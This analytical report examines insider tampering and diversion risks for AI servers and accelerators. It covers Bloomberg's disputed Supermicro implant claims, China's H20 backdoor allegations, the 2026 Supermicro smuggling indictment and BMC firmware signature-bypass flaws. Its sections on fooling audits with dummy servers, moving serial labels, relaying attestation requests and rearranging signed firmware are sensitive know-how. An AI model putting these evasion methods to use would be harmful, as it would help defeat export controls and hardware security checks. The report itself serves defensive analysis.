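Public cases include only tampering that somebody discovered, so they can't show how common it is. They probably also make tampering seem more likely to be discovered, and the people behind it less skilled, than is true. Investigators in the Tipton inquiry knew of four rigged jackpots when Thomas H. Miller, the retired Iowa deputy attorney general who oversaw it, compared them to cockroaches in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jackpot fixing inquiry expands* (2015). He said that finding one means assuming there are 100 more. The 100 is a figure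 of speech, but Tipton later admitted to rigging a Kansas jackpot that was not among the four.

Tipton and his associates tried to collect jackpots in five states, and only Iowa was suspicious enough to withhold payment. If they had left the Iowa ticket unclaimed, the other four payouts might never have attracted attention. This suggests a detection rate of about one in five, but that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from a single scheme. The rate is probably lower for espionage, which does not require anyone to claim a prize.

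None of the confirmed cases in this section involves an insider altering an AI server or accelerator, and the warnings about AI hardware discussed earlier don't identify one. Bloomberg's reports of spy chips on server boards remain disputed, and the 2026 Supermicro prosecution concerns diversion rather than tampering.

The absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that AI servers are safe. If insiders had altered AI hardware five times, and each case had the same one in five chance of exposure as Tipton's jackpots, the chance that none had been exposed would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. With a 5% chance of exposure, it would be about 77%. Mass tampering with AI servers would be harder to hide because many buyers could notice the same change, as happened with the TV boxes.

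## Disputed claims of tampering in servers and AI chips

Two prominent claims of secret access built into server hardware remain unproved. Bloomberg reported that spies had planted chips on boards made for Supermicro, an American server maker, and China's internet regulator asked NVIDIA about back doors in one of its accelerators. Supermicro and NVIDIA deny the claims.

### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

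In 2015 Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, which sold video-compression software on servers that Supermicro assembled. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hired a security company to examine Elemental, and the company tested several of the servers in Ontario, Canada. Bloomberg's *The Big Hack* (2018) reported that the testers found a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that was not in the board's design. It also reported that Amazon then told the US authorities, whose investigators concluded that the chips gave attackers a hidden way into any network containing an altered server.

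According to Bloomberg, investigators found that the chips had been added to the boards at factories run by Supermicro's subcontractors in China. Two officials blamed operatives from a unit of the Chinese army. One official said the attack had affected almost 30 companies, including a major bank and Apple. Three senior Apple insiders said the company had found malicious chips on its Supermicro boards in the summer of 2015. Apple stopped buying from Supermicro the following year, for reasons it called unrelated.

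Bloomberg gave anonymity to all 17 people who it said had confirmed the altered hardware or other parts of the story. Each part had fewer sources. One official and two AWS insiders gave the detailed account of events at Amazon, while three Apple insiders and four officials supported the claim about Apple. Officials who learned of an investigation from the same briefing would not be independent witnesses, and readers cannot tell how many officials had seen an altered board. Bloomberg disclosed that its parent company had been a Supermicro customer and had found no sign of the problem.

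### What would prove it

Outsiders could check a claim that a board was altered if its owner supplied the board with the extra part still attached, along with a custody record since delivery to rule out a later addition. A laboratory that neither side chose would then photograph and X-ray the board and compare it with the approved design and with other boards from the same batch. Manufacturers change suppliers and leave spaces for optional parts, so an unfamiliar component may be legitimate, and the laboratory would also have to open it and show what it does.

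The owner should also issue an incident report under its own name, giving dates, serial numbers and the behaviour that raised suspicion. Without one, investigators cannot trace the board to a factory or warn the buyers of boards made alongside it.

Even this would prove only that somebody altered the board. Showing that factory insiders did it would take further evidence, such as a confession or the same part in sealed boards straight from the production line. In the payment terminal case, police had hundreds of altered machines but could not say who had altered them.

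Bloomberg's 2018 report of malicious chips on server boards was not backed by a public specimen, independent imaging or a named incident report. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought the attack plausible but did not believe the report. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared, and that spies have easier and less obvious ways to plant back doors in networking equipment.

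### The denials and Supermicro's audit

Apple (2018) said that it had investigated each time Bloomberg contacted it over the previous year and had found no evidence for the claims. In the statement reprinted in MacRumors' *Apple Further Refutes Bloomberg Report Suggesting Chinese Spies Tampered With iCloud Servers* (2018), Apple also said that about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000, held data from Topsy, a search company it had bought. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused their story with its 2016 discovery of an infected driver.

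Amazon's denial was just as broad. In *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*, AWS said it had never found modified hardware in any Elemental or Amazon system and had not taken part in an investigation with the government. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, joined Apple's chief executive in calling for a retraction and said Bloomberg had "offered no proof", according to MacDailyNews (2018). Supermicro told Reuters that no customer had ever reported a malicious chip and no government agency had contacted it about one. Fortune (2018) reported that Bloomberg stood by its story.

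These denials are hard to explain as careful wording. Listed companies that lie about such a matter risk lawsuits from investors, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress. But all three companies had a commercial reason to deny the story. Apple also said it inspects new servers for vulnerabilities and updates their firmware, but neither step would necessarily reveal an added chip.

The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. According to ITPro's *Supermicro finds no evidence of China spy chip infiltration*, no official investigation preceded these statements, so they were based on what the agencies had heard rather than on findings from the boards. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in December 2018 that he had seen nothing to support the story. No other reporters had corroborated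 it by then, according to Business Insider (2018).

Supermicro commissioned the only known examination of its boards. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that the investigations firm Nardello & Co had carried it out (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*). According to Supermicro (2018), the firm tested the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by the companies the article named, and more recent boards. Supermicro said the firm found no malicious hardware after a physical examination and a range of functional tests.

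The result is evidence against a change to every board of those types, but much weaker evidence against a change to a few boards meant for chosen customers. Supermicro called the sample representative without giving its size. If one board in 1,000 carried an implant and the firm tested 100 boards perfectly, its chance of finding one would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Supermicro also chose and paid the firm, and did not identify any of the boards as coming from the Elemental servers that Bloomberg had described, which were the most important evidence.

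### The 2021 follow-up

In *The Long Hack*, published in February 2021, the same two Bloomberg journalists described the planted chips as part of a longer history in which US officials had suspected, investigated and monitored Chinese tampering with Supermicro products without telling the company or the public (Robertson and Riley, 2021).

| Alleged incident | What somebody allegedly changed | Would it take a factory insider? | Who vouched for it |
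|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Pentagon servers | Code in the chips that start the machine | Not necessarily; an infected update could do the same | People Bloomberg interviewed |
| 2014, Intel | Nothing before delivery; one server downloaded malware from a supplier's update site | No | People Bloomberg interviewed |
| 2015, Elemental and Amazon | A tiny chip added to the board | Yes, or someone in transit | An anonymous official and two AWS insiders |
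| 2015, Apple | Malicious chips on boards | Yes, or someone in transit | Three anonymous insiders and four officials |
| 2015, FBI warnings to companies | An extra chip holding back door code | Yes, or someone in transit | People who said the FBI had briefed them |

If the claims are true, the Intel incident was a hack of a supplier's website, not insider tampering, and the Pentagon incident involved altered firmware, though Data Center Dynamics summarised it as secret chips on the boards. The difference matters because an inspector can see an added chip in an X-ray but has to read out the contents of a genuine chip to find bad code.

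Bloomberg's 2021 follow-up was better sourced than its 2018 story. Its sources included 14 former officials, according to Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*. Bloomberg also quoted a former chief information officer of NASA and technology workers who said the FBI had briefed them. But a briefing shows only what the FBI believed, and Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced.

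Data Center Dynamics also highlighted the claim most relevant to insiders, that the FBI began monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012. Monitoring establishes only suspicion. A criminal charge, with evidence the defence could test, would support that suspicion much more strongly. Government agencies declined to comment on the article.

Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted an NSA statement to Bloomberg that the agency "cannot confirm" that the incident described ever occurred. That is weaker than a denial, because an agency could give the same answer if it knew nothing or if the matter were secret. Later decisions by Supermicro and its customers do not settle the matter either. *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, which Prucková compiled for NATO's cyber defence centre, notes that Supermicro moved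 its manufacturing out of China, while some US agencies went on buying its products, reportedly for unclassified work. Trade tariffs or worried customers could explain the move just as well as a real attack.

### Showing that an implant could work

Several engineers tested whether the chip in Bloomberg's story was technically possible. Most looked at the BMC, the server's remote-management computer. *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, identifies the BMC as the part to which the alleged implant was attached.

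Nicolas Oberli of Kudelski Security used off-the-shelf parts to model how an implant could communicate with a server through its BMC. Hackaday (2018) noted that he did not intend the hardware as a practical attack. In *Modchips of the State*, a December 2018 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, Trammell Hudson presented a working implant with abilities similar to those Bloomberg had described. It sat on the connection between the BMC and the memory chip that stores the BMC's firmware. The talk's abstract calls such an attack "definitely possible" and adds that an attacker could reach the BMC without creating network traffic that the owner would readily notice.

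Hudson opened by saying that he did not know the true story behind the Supermicro reports. His demonstration covered the electronics. For Bloomberg's account to be true, people would also have had to understand the board's design, gain access to the production line, get the part past the factory's checks, and get the altered boards to the right customers.

Demonstrating that such an implant could work can add little to the probability that somebody planted one. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thought there was an 80% chance that the implant could work, and a 10% chance that somebody had planted one if it could. The probability that one was planted would be 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. A successful demonstration would raise the 80% to almost 100%, but the probability that one was planted would rise only to about 10%.

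The lack of a public specimen is evidence against the attack. If a real attack on almost 30 companies had an 80% chance of producing a public specimen by now, its absence would lower the 10% probability to about 2%. If secrecy cut that chance to 40%, the probability would fall only to about 6%. Much of the disagreement about Bloomberg's reports is over how likely a specimen was to surface, which depends on how well a classified investigation can keep dozens of companies and their boards out of public view.

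An engineer writing on the site Securing Hardware was confident that the story contained some truth, and equally confident that details "get lost in translation" when people without hardware training pass them on. A real incident with altered firmware could plausibly have become a story about an added chip in this way, but nobody has shown that it did.

### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20, a weaker accelerator, to meet American limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip and submit documents. A summons is not usually an administrative penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), so this one was not a finding against NVIDIA.

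When China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, 2025). The lawmakers' proposal concerned future chips, the experts' claim concerned what NVIDIA could build, and the regulator cited no test of an H20.

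Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, went further and said that hardware back doors could allow a remote shutdown, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. Chinese experts in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) were more careful and discussed the damage to NVIDIA if someone validated the risks.

Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips have no back doors and give nobody remote access or control. Its chief security officer said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

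If NVIDIA had deliberately built in a shutdown function, that would not be insider tampering, but buyers, like Crypto AG's customers, could not rely on the vendor's own checks to find it.

Much of the argument since then has been about location, which can be checked without a hidden circuit in the chip. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a method that times a signal's round trip between the chip and several servers in known places. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. Combined with the identity key that attestation already uses, this would show roughly where a particular chip is, provided its owner allows the connection. In March 2026, the foreign affairs committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill that would require location checks for advanced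 AI chips.

In November 2026, US Representative Bill Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately admitted that the company could track its chips, contrary to its public position (Kahan, 2026, *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, on the Israeli news site Ynet). His account is second-hand evidence that NVIDIA can track its chips, but it does not show that any H20 reported its location without its owner's knowledge or that NVIDIA could switch one off.

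Later that month NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The customer installs a small program on its servers, which sends each GPU's identity and operating data to a service NVIDIA manages. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and is neither a GPS unit in the chip nor a remote off switch. NVIDIA's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company had deployed it to help detect smuggling (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The tool is evidence for the Chinese regulator's claim that NVIDIA can locate chips, but only where customers run the software, and it is not evidence for the claim about remote shutdown.

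China's purchases of NVIDIA chips are weak evidence of whether its regulator found back doors in them. China reportedly approved the purchase of 400,000 of NVIDIA's more powerful H200 chips in January 2026, which would be surprising if it had proof of back doors in the company's hardware. Yet The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that by November NVIDIA was selling only small numbers there because Beijing was slow to approve purchases. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, blamed this on Beijing's wish to keep investment in China's own chip industry (BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market* (2026)).

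If the shutdown claim is true, China is well placed to prove it, because its laboratories can obtain H20 chips. They would have to disable an unaltered H20 by sending it a command without the owner's consent, and publish enough detail for a laboratory abroad to repeat the result. NVIDIA would have a harder time disproving the claim, since a failed search for a hidden command does not prove that none exists. An outside review of the H20's firmware would answer only part of the question, because it would not cover the chip's circuits.

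## The Supermicro diversion case as a test of custody records and inspections

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people who worked for or with Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that they sold servers containing restricted NVIDIA accelerators to a company in Southeast Asia, knowing the machines would go on to China, and deceived the staff and officials who checked. Supermicro is not a defendant, and the charges are unrelated to Bloomberg's earlier, disputed reports of planted chips involving the company.

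The charges allege diversion, but they describe in unusual detail how insiders at an AI server maker got past shipment holds, audits and serial-number checks, which are much the same controls an honest buyer relies on. Only one of the three defendants has admitted guilt, so the roles of the other two remain allegations.

### The route to China

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker and contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers with customers in China, and directed executives of a firm called Company-1 in the indictment to order servers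 as if for its own use.

Supermicro often assembled these servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, which sent them on to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Exporting the servers to China required a licence from the US Department of Commerce, which nobody had.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", the date new American export restrictions were due to start. The US government dropped those restrictions before they took effect, but the older ban on unlicensed sales to China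 stayed in force.

Supermicro's chain-of-custody records could have been accurate for every one of these servers, because the company did deliver them to the declared buyer and the diversion happened afterwards. Records that end when the customer signs for delivery cannot show where the goods go next, so Supermicro depended on checks at the customer's premises.

Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as the Bangkok firm OBON, citing unnamed people. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing, and Bloomberg could not reach it for comment. Import records fit the identification. OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply when Supermicro paused shipments in October 2024 and rose again in April and May 2025. But the records would look the same if OBON were an honest customer, because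 the servers did arrive.

### How each control allegedly failed

Company-1 brought in $99.7 million of revenue in fiscal 2024, making it Supermicro's 11th-largest customer. In October 2024, Supermicro's compliance team paused shipments to Company-1 and began an audit. Gerut reports that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor on Supermicro's staff to carry out the audit.

Company-1 also had to show that it had enough data centre space to run the equipment, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that it did, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The same account describes Liaw and Chang taking steps to get the compliance team's holds removed. The team paused shipments a second time in April 2025 but quickly lifted the hold. Prosecutors allege that the $510 million of diversions took place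 over a period of weeks beginning late that month.

Compliance staff ordered another audit for August 2025. The real servers were gone by then, so the conspirators allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with dummies, which were non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun estimated that the job would need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. The auditor was allegedly off site at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that Sun sent photographs and videos of the dummies instead. Sun told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly placed more orders within days.

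In December 2025 an officer from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, came to inspect the servers. Beforehand, Sun and another broker had allegedly loosened shipping labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto dummy servers and their boxes. Gerut reports that Sun introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

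All of these checks relied on something the people under suspicion could supply or influence. Company-1 provided the leases and the warehouses, Chang allegedly influenced the choice of auditor, and Sun sent the pictures. An auditor who never enters the warehouse has almost no chance of recognising a replica, and would almost certainly have missed the replicas even with a complete inventory of 2,107 units.

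Seniority also mattered, because a warehouse worker who wanted a shipment released would have to persuade somebody, whereas Liaw was a founder and director whose job was to increase sales. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, quotes David Rybicki, a defence lawyer with no stated role in the case, who called the episode a serious compliance failure and the scheme "pretty sophisticated". The sophistication was mostly in the logistics, and no part of the scheme required an engineer.

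### How the scheme came to light

Several days after the August audit, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked Supermicro to hold all shipments to Company-1, according to Bloomberg. In TechRadar's slightly different account, the bureau told Supermicro that Company-1 was diverting its orders, and the hold followed a further audit, also with dummies. In both accounts, the government stopped the shipments after the company's own audit had apparently gone well.

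The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first alerted the bureau, and it credited neither a custody record nor an audit. The compliance team had been right to worry about the sudden rise in orders, but its two earlier holds ended. The bureau's request for a hold was still in force when the indictment appeared, and nobody at Supermicro had the authority to withdraw it.

It is also unclear whether the dummies fooled the officer in December. Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, the bureau already suspected Company-1, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the boxes. Supermicro's chief executive wrote to stakeholders that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team" (Supermicro (2026)), which may be true of an earlier stage. Even if the officer expected a sham, the inspection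 had some use because it gave Sun an occasion to lie to a federal official, which the indictment accuses him of doing.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from the defendants' own messages. In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling NVIDIA chips and wrote "I'm very concerned Wally". Prosecutors say the group used encrypted messaging apps, so prosecutors must have obtained the texts without intercepting them in transit, perhaps from a phone or a participant. Buyers and vendors don't have prosecutors' power to collect such evidence.

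### Pleas, trial date and the board's review

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. According to the Indian Express, the four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had only three counts and did not include obstruction. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. His plea settles that there was a conspiracy and that he took part, but it does not bind Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty.

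Liaw's trial is due to start in March 2027. The court postponed it from November 2026 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the subpoenaed documents might help the defence (Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department called Chang a fugitive in March, and he had not appeared in court by 10 October, so Bloomberg's report in May that he had pleaded not guilty looks mistaken.

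Supermicro's independent directors published the results of their own investigation on 20 August 2026. Their lawyers and forensic accountants examined the transactions in the indictment and those of selected other customers. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, and they did not find that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties (Supermicro (2026)).

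The wording of both findings limits what they cover. "Current" excludes Liaw, who had left by then, and "directly" excludes sales through an intermediary, which is what prosecutors allege. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, but did not name them or describe what they did. The board also adopted every recommendation for improving export compliance. Supermicro did not list the recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell whether a future audit would include switching on a server, or whether a sales executive could still press for a hold to be lifted.

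An earlier review is a reason for caution about this one. In 2024, after the auditor Ernst & Young resigned, a new Supermicro director examined 11 export transactions that the auditor had flagged. She saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls, although the alleged scheme was running at the time. Her finding is compatible with the scheme's existence. If 5% of a company's export transactions were fraudulent, 11 picked at random would all be legitimate 57% of the time (0.95^11), and a document review could easily miss a fraudulent sale with forged paperwork.

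Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and it set up its in-house export control programme around that time. Neither Liaw nor the other founders faced charges in that case.

Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted two senior Supermicro employees and others over a separate set of servers, though the company says it is not a target there (Notebookcheck). Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was investigating Supermicro and complained of limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The company replied that it had been responsive.

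### Labels altered, servers untouched

The three original charges concern export controls, smuggling and defrauding the government, and none involves altering a server's components or firmware. Moving a serial-number sticker is tampering because it falsifies an identity label, but here it was done to hide the absence of the real machines. The customers in China wanted working servers, so the defendants had good reason not to alter the hardware.

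The case is therefore good evidence that labels, leases and photographs can fail against insiders, and Sun's plea makes it considerably stronger than an untested allegation. It provides no evidence about cryptographic checks, because none of the published accounts describes anyone using one. It also does not show whether an insider could alter firmware at Supermicro. Someone able to get a held shipment released could probably also get a doubtful one past a quality inspector, but nobody has alleged that this happened.

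A dummy server has no working accelerators, so almost any test that involved electricity would have exposed it.

| Check | Would a non-working replica fail it? | How a diverter could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting boxes | No | Fill the boxes with replicas |
| Reading serial-number labels | No | Move the real labels onto the replicas |
| Switching on randomly chosen servers | Yes | Steer the inspector to a few genuine machines |
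| Reading serial numbers from the running machine | Yes | Program the expected numbers into cheaper working servers |
| Asking the accelerators to attest their identity | Yes | Relay the request to the real servers elsewhere |
| Comparing electricity use with the equipment declared | Yes | Run other equipment on the same supply |

Switching machines on need not take long, because diversion for profit involves many units and a small random sample is likely to include a replica. If one server in ten were a replica, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9^30). If nearly all were replicas, as prosecutors allege, one or two servers would be enough. The inspector has to choose the servers in person on the day, because Sun could have chosen which machines to photograph.

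Attestation can help show which accelerators are present, because moving a sticker to another machine does not move the chip's identity key. But a correctly signed reply proves only that the genuine chip is reachable. If the replica contained a cheap computer with an internet connection, it could pass the inspector's random number to the real server in China and return the signed reply. The inspector should therefore connect directly to the machine and cut off its other connections.

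An eight-accelerator server of this kind can draw 10 kilowatts or more, and a warehouse may have no suitable socket for switching one on. Even without access to the machines, an inspector could check a customer's claim to be using them against its electricity contract. Running 2,107 such servers would take at least 21 megawatts before cooling, so the contract should have been very large. A customer with thousands of expensive servers still in their boxes needed a convincing explanation.

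Taiwanese prosecutors describe a similar gap. Focus Taiwan reports that buyers had to be on an NVIDIA whitelist, and that sales staff and technicians from two companies had to inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers. The defendants allegedly concealed that the data centre named in an order for 130 servers did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for them. Notebookcheck reports that NVIDIA and Supermicro employees took part in an inspection. The authorities later seized 56 servers that were ready to leave. The rule relied on inspectors whose employers would profit from the sale, whereas a grid operator's record of the site's capacity would have been independent.

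### End-use checks, hidden trackers and chip location

The December 2025 visit was an end-use check, in which American officials confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared and serve the declared purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security has reported more than 1,000 of these checks in a year, covering controlled goods of every kind. Grunewald estimates that every million AI chips would require about 70 inspections a month, or 840 a year, which would take up most of a programme of 1,000 checks. The estimate also assumes that inspectors can tell when a chip is missing, which they could not do if a convincing replica had taken its place.

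Chip smuggling extends far beyond one company. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, less than half of the central estimate. The rest is an inference about undocumented smuggling, which explains the wide range.

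The US government is also relying more on licences. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the Commerce Department has said it will require them for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for some American-headquartered firms. A licence application lets officials question a buyer before the servers leave, but it would not by itself catch a false lease.

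Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China. People in the server trade described trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, and in one 2024 case the trackers were inside the machines as well as on the boxes. The position matters because a tracker in the packaging would have stayed behind when Company-1's logistics firm repacked the servers, whereas one inside the chassis would have gone to China unless someone found it.

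Such trackers also complicate acceptance inspections. An AI developer that finds a hidden radio in a new server cannot easily tell whether its own government or a spy put it there. The custody record probably would not mention a government tracker, because the authorities would want to keep it secret from the carrier. The developer should treat the radio as tampering and hold the server until somebody accountable explains it.

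Checking a chip's location remotely requires no hidden parts or repeated visits, and would also expose the relay trick. Guangzhou is about 1,700 kilometres from Bangkok, so light in optical fibre needs at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip. If a server that is supposed to be in Bangkok never answers a computer near Bangkok in less than that, its location is unconfirmed. The chip must sign its reply very quickly, because the test can't distinguish a delay in signing from a delay caused by distance.

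No such check protected the servers in this case. The House committee's bill would require one, but NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool works only if the customer installs it, and a buyer in China with smuggled servers would not. NVIDIA could still notice that a customer with 2,000 servers had never connected any of them, but it would then have to send someone to the warehouse to switch the machines on.

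## Firmware and attestation flaws found in shipped AI servers

Cryptographic checks would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro diversion case, but such checks have weaknesses. In shipped servers, researchers found private keys that anyone could download and signature checks that accepted altered firmware. Such flaws let people without access to the vendor's signing keys tamper with a server. Nobody has shown that an insider planted any of them.

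### A signature check that accepted altered firmware

Supermicro signs its BMC firmware, so a BMC should reject any altered update. Each update file holds several parts, including the bootloader, which runs first, and the kernel, the core of the BMC's operating system. The file also lists the parts that the signature covers. The BMC hashes those parts together and checks the result against the signature.

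The flaw was that the BMC took this list from the file it was checking. Researchers moved the genuine parts to unused space in the file, changed the list to match, and put their own code where the BMC would run it. The BMC hashed the genuine parts, found the signature valid, and installed the altered file.

Supermicro credits Alexander Tereshkin, of NVIDIA's security research team, with reporting the first version of this flaw, CVE-2024-10237. (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed flaws.) Supermicro released a fix in January 2025, but the firmware security company Binarly bypassed it, as Ivanov explained in *Broken Trust* (2025). Binarly bypassed the second fix too, and Ivanov examined the third in *Have you patched?* (2026).

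| Fix released | What the new check required | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Every listed part is in a permitted place | A false list, placed ahead of the genuine one, that used only permitted places (CVE-2025-7937) |
| September 2025 | The list itself is in the right place | A false list in the right place, because the signature did not have to cover it (CVE-2025-12006) |
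| January 2026 | The signature covers the list that the BMC actually uses | Nothing that Binarly could find |

The September fix also removed the checks that Supermicro had added in January, which made the next bypass easier. Newer boards store the list in a different format, but the same approach worked on them. Supermicro fixed the flaw in these boards, CVE-2025-6198, in September 2025, but Binarly defeated the fix (CVE-2025-12007). Binarly had broken both September fixes by October, according to its conference presentation *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026).

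Supermicro's bulletin on the last two flaws lists more than 120 boards and other products across four generations, including boards for GPU servers, with a fixed firmware version for each. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of the flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-12006, but rated its technical impact as "total", according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*.

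Supermicro rated all four flaws Binarly found 7.2 out of 10 for severity. The score is not higher partly because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC. That access is hard for an outside hacker to get, but a technician who loads firmware at a factory or an integrator has it as part of the job, so the score understates the risk from insiders. Before the fixes, such a technician could have installed altered firmware without the signing key or the help of anyone who held it.

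An ordinary acceptance inspection would probably have missed the problem. These BMCs should have passed the SL5 draft's test for unsigned firmware, because their check failed only on files that someone had carefully rearranged. Product descriptions were no more reliable. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists a root of trust, signed firmware and protection against returning to old versions for its X13 generation, with a note that some features may not apply to every product. But in 2025 Ivanov installed an older firmware version on one X13 board, the X13SEM-F.

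The same board's root of trust checked only the bootloader at start-up, so Binarly's altered kernel still ran. An attestation that measured only the bootloader would also have missed the change. To catch it, the buyer needs a measurement of all the BMC's firmware and a reference value for each part.

Ivanov concluded that the January 2026 update fixed the flaws, with two reservations. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in a less protected part of the BMC than the old ones, so someone who already controls the BMC's operating system could bypass them. Supermicro also kept the same signing keys, although changing them would have made updated BMCs reject every older, flawed release. Other checks now block those releases, but Ivanov recommended new keys as more reliable.

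Installing the update does not prove that a server is clean, because an already altered BMC could report success without installing it. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a presentation on BMC security, describes malware called iLOBleed, discovered in 2021 on HPE servers, that faked its own upgrade and stayed in place. It could also wipe the server's disks on command. No one has shown that the malware was present before delivery. A buyer who suspects tampering should read the contents of the BMC's memory chip with separate equipment. This requires opening the server, so it is practical only for a sample.

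### Flaws that needed no password

AMI, an American company, supplies BMC firmware to many server makers, so one flaw in its code can affect several brands. The hardware security company Eclypsium found such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, and disclosed it in March 2025. The flaw let anyone who could reach the BMC over a network create an administrator account with a single web request and no password, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*. AMI had issued a patch, but each server maker then had to release its own update.

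Nobody had reported attacks using the flaw when Eclypsium disclosed it. On 25 June 2025, CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Moore. CISA did not name the victims or the attackers, and the listing is not evidence that anyone used the flaw on servers before delivery.

This flaw could still help an insider. During rack tests, an integrator may connect the BMCs of many servers to one network, and an agency worker with a laptop could then take control of any that have a flaw like this, without a password or signing key. The servers' own logs might be the only record. Installing lasting malware would then take a second weakness, such as the one in Supermicro's signature check. However, the Supermicro and AMI flaws were in different firmware, and Binarly and Eclypsium demonstrated them separately.

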